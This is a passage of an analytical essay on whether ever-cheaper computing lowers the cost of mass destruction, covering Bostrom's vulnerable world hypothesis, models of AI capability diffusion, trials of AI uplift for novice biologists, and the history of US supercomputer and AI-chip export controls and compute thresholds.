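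Specialised designs have brought large gains and could bring some more. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Removing all of that overhead would give 3.3 doublings, though their 207-fold estimate already includes part of this gain. Recent progress has been poor, at least for 16-bit work, since the B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 2.2 times the speed. Analogue circuits, which calculate with continuous voltages instead of 0s and 1s, might do better. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware beyond conventional digital chips. Veedrac's review is a reason for caution about all such proposals. By 2025 little was being heard of most of the new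 memory technologies he had counted on in 2021, and he concluded that novel nanotechnologies have "a really, really bad base rate".

Only reversible computing could get past Landauer's bound. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it need not erase anything. It can also recover most of the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat, but only if it charges them gradually. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to roughly a tenth, so the user needs ten times as many circuits to get that saving and still do the same work in the same time. At the H100's 2023 price, this would save about $2,700 of electricity but require another $270,000 of chips. Reversible computing will make economic sense only when hardware is much cheaper relative to the power it uses.

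## Models of how cheaper computing spreads dangerous capabilities

Joy's warning assumes both that home computers will become a million times more powerful and that cheap computing makes mass destruction cheap. Other writers have argued for versions of the second claim, and one group has put part of it into equations. Nearly free computing makes a project cheap only if computing was almost the whole cost, or if computing can replace the skill, materials and time that the project also needs.

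### From cheap design to small groups of attackers

Joy argued that cheaper computing makes a dangerous organism or device cheaper to design, and that an attacker then doesn't need a large factory because the organism or device can copy itself. He also expected commerce to spread the tools, because companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale, whereas governments had developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories.

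Computing affects only the design, and one of Joy's examples is evidence against the idea that the rest is easy. He thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski was clever, patient and willing to kill, so if his lack of training in biology protected people, then training was a barrier, and a faster computer doesn't obviously remove it.

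Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, turned the idea into a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by one point every 18 months. People usually quote it without a reference. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* credits Yudkowsky without naming a source and dates the saying to nearly twenty years after a remark he made in 1996. Internet users were arguing about it by October 2015. Yudkowsky argued more carefully in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", that cheaper computing lets people build AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, and does nothing by itself to make the AI safe.

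IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the joke were literally true and destroying the world took an IQ of 160, about one person in 32,000 would qualify, or 250,000 people in a population of eight billion. Thirty years later the threshold would be 140, and 31 million people would qualify, about 120 times as many. When a requirement excludes nearly everyone, lowering it a little can greatly increase the number of people who meet it. But nobody has measured such a threshold, and intelligence is only one of the requirements. Building a nuclear bomb, for example, also requires material such as plutonium.

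### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this worry more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have so far avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than special care.

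He asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

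The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

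Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, including arms races and accidents. The kind closest to Joy's fear, Type-1, arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people with apocalyptic motives make devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still create this vulnerability if a single attack is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

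The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share of them who would choose to. If ten million people were able and one in a million of them were willing, there would be ten attackers. If cheaper computing raised the number able to 100 million, there would be a hundred. Cheaper computing has no obvious effect on the share who are willing, and it makes more people able only if a lack of computing power is what stops them.

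Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Humanity's survival so far can't settle the question, because people would also have survived if black balls exist but nobody has drawn one yet.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how falling costs spread the ability to train AI models. A developer spends *i* dollars on training, which buys *b* arithmetic operations, which produce a model with performance *p*:

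b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The function f_h is the price-performance of the hardware, and f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Together they make up f_c, which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. Hardware and algorithms both improve with time, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* each year.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, cheaper chips would explain only a fourfold drop over that period. The remaining factor of at least 50 must have come mostly from better algorithms.

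Cheaper computing has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget achieves more, which benefits large spenders too. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a new capability when its performance passes a threshold. Large spenders reach that threshold first, then medium-sized ones, and eventually individuals.

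To illustrate how long this might take, suppose three developers keep their training budgets fixed, and the largest has just reached a dangerous capability. Computing per dollar grows by 40.8% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed. In the last column, better algorithms also halve the computing required every nine months, as they did in image recognition between 2012 and 2022.

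| Developer | Training budget | Delay with better hardware only | Delay with better hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | $100 million | None | None |
| Smaller company | $1 million | 13 years | 3.6 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 34 years | 9 years |

In this example, better algorithms do more than better chips to bring the capability within an individual's reach. By the time the individual has the capability, the large company can train a model with 100,000 times as much effective computing, so it is still far ahead.

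Pilz and colleagues conclude that large spenders will generally encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments would then have only a few companies to watch and some time to prepare before others catch up. The lead may be longer than the simple model implies, because the largest developers have raised their budgets and stopped publishing their best methods. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

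The delay can also be much shorter. In the basic model, people can use only the AI models they train themselves, but a developer may sell access to a model, publish its parameters or have them stolen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the training cost and pays only to run it. Developers may also overlook a dangerous capability until after release, in which case developing the model first gives no warning.

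Small developers can also catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, the leaders' models will eventually be no better at it than anyone else's.

Pilz and colleagues make another exception for specialised biological models, some of which need little computing. They cite one that took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A single H100 could train it in a few days. Computing is already a small obstacle for models of that size, so a further fall in its price would change little.

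### What a millionfold gain does to a budget

The model of Pilz and colleagues predicts how well an AI system performs, but not what it costs a person to cause harm with one, which depends on more than computing. According to a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), computing power improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades, while its effects on society and the economy were more gradual. People don't value computing for its own sake, and it is hard to find ways to turn it into things they do value.

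The same reasoning applies to harmful projects. If a project needs *C* dollars of computing and *R* dollars of everything else, and computing per dollar improves by a factor *G*, then

total cost = C/G + R

Amdahl's law uses the same arithmetic to calculate the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical projects that each cost $10 million at the start.

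| | Computing is 95% of cost | Computing is 5% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at the start | $9,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Everything else | $500,000 | $9,500,000 |
| Total after a thousandfold gain | $509,500 | $9,500,500 |
| Total after a millionfold gain | $500,010 | $9,500,001 |
| Greatest possible reduction | 20-fold | 1.05-fold |

A thousandfold gain makes the first project almost 20 times cheaper. A millionfold gain saves only about $9,500 more. The second project hardly gets cheaper.

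So the size of the hardware gain matters less to Joy's warning than it first appears. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, thirty years would bring a 29,000-fold gain instead of a millionfold one, but each project would cost nearly the same with either gain. Even a 19-fold gain, which takes less than nine years at that rate, would cut the first project's cost to $1 million.

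A millionfold gain in computing would make a $10 million project at least half a million times cheaper only if everything except computing cost no more than $10. Few harmful projects come close to that, though breaking a code by trying every key may be one. Designing a nuclear weapon takes a lot of computing, but building one still takes fissile material.

The equation leaves out new projects that cheap computing makes possible. After a millionfold gain, a search that would once have cost $10 billion costs $10,000, but nobody would have listed it as an affordable project before then. The equation also treats *R* as fixed, although other technologies can lower it and computing may replace some of what *R* pays for.

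### The other costs in biology

Some other costs in biology have fallen very fast. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of reading a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. That is a halving about every 14 months, faster than the 18 months Joy assumed for computing. The price of writing DNA fell more slowly, by very roughly a hundredfold over two decades. Most of these savings came from new chemistry and laboratory machines, so they would have reached researchers even if computers had improved much less.

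Lack of skill has been a more persistent obstacle. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists who had worked in past weapons programmes. She found that the work depended on hands-on knowledge that written instructions conveyed badly, and on teams that stayed together long enough to develop it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s killed no one.

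A project that depends on several difficult steps can fail at any of them. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. A computer that guaranteed the success of one step would raise the project's chance to only about 6%.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' misuse filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus.

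Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI greatly raised or greatly lowered the success rate.

Hong and colleagues tracked partial progress on 22 steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. They combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI helped people get started and follow a procedure, but it often gave wrong technical details, which beginners would struggle to catch. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

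The models' test scores had suggested a bigger effect. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beginners do gain a lot from AI when the work stays on the computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. AI therefore seems to make knowledge easier to acquire much more than it does manual skill.

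Five beginners in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks in eight weeks with no help but the internet, so skill is a lower barrier than accounts of the old weapons programmes might suggest. However, Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody had to hide their work. Someone planning an attack would have to arrange all of that and then face further difficulties that the trial did not model. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. It did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer.

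### Whether society can apply the brakes

Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of tunnel vision, of following the technology and leaving out the society around it. They said futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy's argument does this when it moves from designing a disease to manufacturing it.

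Brown and Duguid developed the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted cars with nuclear engines the size of a typewriter and dismissed the remaining problems as details. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but the country built only about 100 because of technical problems, protests, regulation and cost. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and lawsuits held them back.

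These examples show that people can slow a technology that companies want to sell. They are less reassuring about a secret attacker, who needs no customers or planning permission and won't stop because of a boycott. Regulation may still obstruct the attacker by restricting what suppliers sell. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. In the cost equation, a rule like that raises *R*, and cheaper computing alone can't lower it again.

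Brown and Duguid also answered Joy's point about replication, arguing that nothing replicates in isolation. A virus needs hosts, and if it kills them too quickly, it can no longer spread. People can also change the conditions it depends on, as they did with sanitation and the reporting of infectious disease. Fixes for a computer virus can spread over the same internet as the virus. Brown and Duguid accepted that new technologies could do terrible damage, but they thought it was an enormous step from there to the end of society.

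Bostrom could also be right, since an event can kill 15% of the world's population without ending society. The two sides disagree more sharply about what to do. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Brown and Duguid warned that exaggerating a threat is itself harmful, citing Thomas Malthus. His theory implied that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold, and it helped justify harsh treatment of the poor. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

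Part of Brown and Duguid's case from 2000 is out of date. They were reassured that machines could not learn in any significant way, but modern AI is built on machines that learn.

### Attack, defence and the replacement of skill

Defenders can use cheaper computing too, and they usually have more money than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large AI developers could use their best models to find security holes in software before people with weaker models can exploit them. This should work fairly well for software, because a repair costs almost nothing to copy and can protect every machine that installs it.

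A version of the cost equation also applies to defence. In January 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and regulators first authorised the vaccine in December. Faster computers could have saved at most a few days of design work. Even if attackers and defenders get the same hardware gain, the side with the smaller *R* benefits more.

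In some fields, attackers may keep the advantage however good the defenders' computers are, because defenders may be unable to turn a lead in AI into protection in time. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that the balance between attack and defence varied widely and that missiles probably favour attack. They fear that biology may also favour attack, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for something harmful that a weaker model had helped to design.

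The more serious problem for the cost equation is that AI may replace skill as well as calculation. Suppose $6 million of the second project's $9.5 million in other costs pays for expert labour. A millionfold gain in computing alone cuts the project's total cost by 5%. If AI could also do all the experts' work for almost nothing, the total would fall from $10 million to $3.5 million, a 65% cut. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 were far from replacing expert skill in the laboratory, though the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that they could already do much of the work experts do at a desk.

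Someone who replaced experts with AI would still need materials, equipment and secrecy, but secrecy would be easier to keep. Anyone who has to recruit four specialists runs the risk that one of them will refuse, make a mistake in public or go to the police. Using AI would remove that risk as well as the specialists' wages, but the cost equation includes only the wages.

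## Export controls on supercomputers and AI chips

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, partly because they could help foreign governments design nuclear weapons, but ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. This is the closest history comes to a test of Joy's worry, because a computing barrier to mass destruction fell and there has been a quarter of a century to observe the effects.

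### Limits that rose faster than Moore's law

US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a certain rating to certain countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that these controls worked until the late 1980s because supercomputers were large and rare and needed long support from their makers. A foreign laboratory could hardly buy and run one in secret. Desktop workstations then began to match their performance, and in 1993 the Clinton administration responded by raising the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

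In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to close allies in tier 1 needed no licence, and exports to tier 2 needed one only for computers above 10,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Tier 3 held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing.

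*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the limits in the table. The ratings of ordinary machines come partly from Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* and partly from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to | Ordinary machines of the time (MTOPS) |
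|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer | – |
| 1993 | 2,000 | The same | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (military: 2,000) | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (military: 6,500 from early 2000) | Pentium III, 733 MHz: 1,710 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
| February 2001 | 85,000 | The same | Pentium III: 930–2,630 |
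| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same | Desktops of 2004: 6,000–12,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The same | – |

The Pentium III ratings in GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) work out to 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz of clock speed. At that rate, the 933-megahertz Dell of 2000 would have scored about 2,180 MTOPS, enough to count as a supercomputer in 1993.

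The civilian limit for tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, faster than the 18 months Joy assumed for the computers themselves. Officials had also begun to treat a larger machine as ordinary. They set the limit of 12,300 to fit a server with eight Intel processors, and the limit of 190,000 reportedly to fit one with 32. A server with eight of the 2002 processors would have rated only about 50,000.

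A single home computer stayed well below these later limits but exceeded the limit for military buyers, which was still 2,000 MTOPS in October 1999. AMD's Athlon scored 2,130, and Motorola's G4, the chip in Apple's Power Mac, scored 2,469.

Clustering, which links ordinary computers so that they work on one problem, undermined the controls even more. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had a cluster. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory warned, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

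MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended mostly on clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between memory and processor. Two machines with the same rating could differ twofold in actual performance. In April 2006 the government replaced it with weighted teraflops (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new unit counts trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, and gives extra weight to vector machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers.

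The new unit was better, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document why they had set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to licences for 29 computers, 28 of which would need no licence under the new limit.

### The PlayStation 2

Japan faced the same problem with Sony's PlayStation 2, a game console that was released there in March 2000 and sold 1.4 million units in about a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cited Japanese newspaper reports that the Trade Ministry thought the console could have military uses. It processed images quickly, as a missile guidance system must.

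Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of goods with military uses. The console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad without a licence, but not two. Violators faced up to five years in prison.

According to Hong, a games journalist, the ministry soon reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and simplified the procedure. Sony's spokesman had predicted that rivals would catch up and force a review of the rules.

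The episode is evidence of how poorly a speed rating measures danger, since a guidance system also needs a missile, sensors and software, none of which Sony sold. It is weaker evidence that home electronics had become weapons technology, although it is often cited as proof of that.

### "Widely available" and "uncontrollable"

American officials raised the limits because they thought they could no longer stop slower machines from spreading. The White House still told Congress in July 1999 that computers had significant military uses, however low their performance rating. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-told example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, little more than half the rating of a good home PC in 1999.

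So everything depended on the claim that control was impossible. Much of the support for that claim came from two studies that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from Stanford University. In the first, from 1995, Seymour Goodman and two colleagues concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They reasoned partly that a maker loses track of its machines about two years after launch, when the first owners start to replace them.

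GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind the conclusion. Goodman and his colleagues had said that computers become hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. They called the cost of tracking no longer tolerable but never estimated it. They also had not assessed whether countries of concern could put such computers to military use, which was part of their assignment, because the government had not collected the data. The second study, in 1998, reported the same gap.

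GAO also criticized the 1999 changes. It said export law did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so nobody could check whether a given computer qualified. The Commerce Department answered that the terms required judgement. The Defense Department expected computers that could hold four or eight processors to sell in the millions, but an industry forecast it had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 for four-processor computers and under 200,000 for eight-processor ones. Germany and Japan, which the White House had named as rival suppliers, had their own export controls.

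GAO was right that the officials' argument was weak, but their conclusion was probably correct, at least for machines of this size. The best evidence for it is GAO's later findings about clusters. The United States had largely allowed sales of processors below 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and anyone with enough of these processors could assemble a machine that the rules forbade.

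### After the barrier fell

The controls also failed to prevent illegal sales. In the mid-1990s a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers according to the GAO, or 16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

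A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, found that how much such computers helped a country design nuclear weapons depended even more on its data from past nuclear tests than on the complexity of the weapon. A country just starting out would probably manage only simple designs. Personal computers were adequate for those, and the designers of the first atomic weapons had used slide rules.

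A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox investigated technology transfers to China and published its findings in May 1999. It judged that high-performance computers were useful for designing warheads but not necessary. It worried about China in particular because China already had nuclear weapons and some test data, and a state with both can use simulation in place of further tests.

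Since then the computing barrier has almost disappeared. In May 2000 Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for American computer exporters, described what he considered a real supercomputer (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). The machine had 2,500 processors and a rating of roughly 5 million MTOPS, and France's Atomic Energy Commission had ordered it to check the reliability of the French nuclear stockpile without new tests.

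A gaming PC of 2026 does 32-bit arithmetic about 15,000 times as fast as the Dell of 2000, which would give it a rating of very roughly 30 million. This overstates its speed in physical simulations, which usually need 64-bit numbers, because gaming cards are slow at 64-bit arithmetic. But NVIDIA's H100, which anyone could rent in October 2026 for about three dollars an hour, is faster than the French machine at 64-bit arithmetic too.

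Over the same years the number of states with nuclear weapons rose from eight to nine. North Korea, the ninth, carried out its first test in 2006 under an almost complete American ban on computer exports. No private group has built a nuclear weapon. Fissile material, test data and experienced people remained scarce, and faster computers do not supply them.

This counts against Joy's argument wherever a dangerous project needs a scarce material. It is weaker evidence about biology, or about attacks that take place entirely on computers. Lack of computing power had never kept simple nuclear weapons out of reach, so its disappearance was not a hard test. The controls also applied to foreign states. An American at home could always buy the fastest PC on the market, and a state is much better placed than an individual to obtain everything else a weapon requires.

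### Chip controls since 2022

The United States returned to controls on computing hardware in October 2022, this time for chips that train and run AI. As Del Sozzo and colleagues set out, the rules score each chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations, and b is the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest score counts.

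The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA therefore slowed the data links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s, using software that made up for the slower links. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition and banned both chips. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small, fast chips.

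NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip on sale in the United States in 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's score. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers abroad buy the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the sales. That would cut the gap to 3.54 times. Per dollar of purchase price, the gap would fall from 5.16 times to 2.57, before any effect of the fee. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 applied the change to China by allowing case-by-case licences for chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the old limit.

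| Best chip available for export | Gap in TPP to the B300 | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H20, under the 2025 rules | 23.6 | 5.16 |
| H200, after December 2025 | 3.54 | 2.57 |

The gap depends heavily on the measure. The B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks the circuits to do, and at 16 bits the B300 is only two to three times as fast as the H200. The rules also leave out how quickly a chip reads its own memory. The H20 reads its memory at about half the B300's rate, so it should run a language model for a single user about half as fast, rather than 24 times slower.

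This erosion differs from that of the 1990s, when foreign and home computers overtook the limit. This time, American chips pulled further ahead of a fixed limit for three years, and then the government chose to relax it. The reasoning is similar, though. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H200 is only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C from China's Huawei. But they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. American export law has long defined foreign availability as comparable quality in sufficient quantity, and the Ascend 910C comes close on quality but falls far short on quantity.

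The controls of the 2020s improve on the earlier ones by restricting components. A buyer can't easily build a forbidden cluster from permitted parts if each part is slow and fast memory is restricted too. Two large loopholes remain. A buyer can get the same total computing power from several times as many weaker chips, though this takes more money and electricity, and companies in restricted countries can rent computing from data centres elsewhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap in computing power will last. They compare the controls to Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery at home during the first industrial revolution.

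Individuals can already buy graphics cards that come near or exceed the limit for data-centre chips. The RTX 5080 in the 2026 gaming PC does 900 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 3,600, three-quarters of the limit. The faster RTX 5090 exceeds that limit.

### Laws that count training computation

Some AI laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model rather than for the hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

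A US executive order of October 2023 had also used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Reaching 10^26 operations is still expensive. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours, costing about $190 million at the rental price of October 2026, so only a few large companies can currently afford to reach the threshold.

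Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both make a fixed computing threshold less effective. Cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed it. If computing per dollar grows by 40.8% a year, the cost of 10^26 operations falls to $1 million in about 15 years. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability while staying below the threshold. If they also halve the computation needed for a given performance every nine months, as in image recognition, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would cost $1 million in about four years. It would then take about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

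Algorithms for large language models may improve at a different rate, but any steady improvement also makes a fixed number of operations a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. The biological model that Pilz and colleagues describe took about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of California's threshold and a thousandth of the special threshold in the revoked order. Lowering the general threshold enough to cover it would also cover a vast number of harmless models.

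### The case for and against a fixed number

A fixed numerical threshold is easy to apply because an exporter can calculate a chip's score before shipping it, and a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before starting it. Neither has to guess how an official will judge their intentions. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that defenders of MTOPS made a similar argument, that an imperfect common standard was better than none.

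A numerical limit can also delay access to faster computers for a roughly predictable time. In 1999 the civilian limit for tier 3 was 7.2 times the rating of a 733-megahertz Pentium III, or 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, a home computer should have caught up in a little over four years. The best desktops of 2004 reached about 12,000 MTOPS, just short of the limit of 12,300. A delay of several years can be useful if a government uses the time, though clusters had made this particular limit ineffective from the start.

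The cost to industry seems to have been smaller than exporters claimed. Between January 1996 and September 1997, only 6% of American high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 countries. In 2004, about 3% of all American exports of computers and components went to China. Hoydysh argued that export profits paid for the research that kept the United States ahead. That is plausible for the industry's exports as a whole, but these countries bought only a few percent of them.

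Fixed performance limits have two problems, whatever number is chosen. Manufacturers can design chips to stay just within them, as NVIDIA did with the H800. The limits also depend on a computer's speed, which doesn't show what it is used for. American inspectors who visited a buyer in the 1990s could confirm where a computer was, but finding out what it was calculating would have required a costly and intrusive search of its data.

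Raising the threshold automatically as computers get faster would keep export controls enforceable. *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that in 1999 John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, wanted to tie the limits to chips that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. The Defense Department refused to accept automatic indexing, and it had a good reason. If a dangerous calculation needs 5,000 MTOPS, it still needs only 5,000 when every shop sells a computer that fast, so an indexed threshold would eventually allow the export of machines that can perform it.

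Gary Milhollin, who directed a research group on nuclear arms control, made a broader form of this objection at the Senate hearing, arguing that export controls could not last if each country may sell whatever another is selling. He proposed looking at buyers as well as machines, and gave the senators a list of 50 Chinese companies. Exporters, he said, should have to apply for a licence to sell to any of them, whatever the limit. Hoydysh, who disagreed with him on most other points, had told him that exporters would welcome more guidance on dangerous buyers.

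The newer AI laws allow for some judgement of this kind. The European Commission can change its threshold or apply the stricter duties to a model below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition. With such provisions, a threshold can work reasonably well for choosing which large developers to examine first. It gives little protection against individuals, who can download a large model that a company has already trained rather than train their own.

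## The falling cost of breaking codes

Codebreaking suits Joy's argument better than any other field because it takes almost nothing except computing. Someone who has intercepted an encrypted message can try keys until one works. Cheaper computing made it possible for individuals to break the main cipher of the late twentieth century this way. Users then switched to longer keys, which cost them almost nothing and once again kept individuals from breaking their messages.

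### Trying every key

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver keep secret. A key of *n* bits can take 2^n values, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the right one, on average, after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the work. The search can be divided among many computers with no loss of efficiency.

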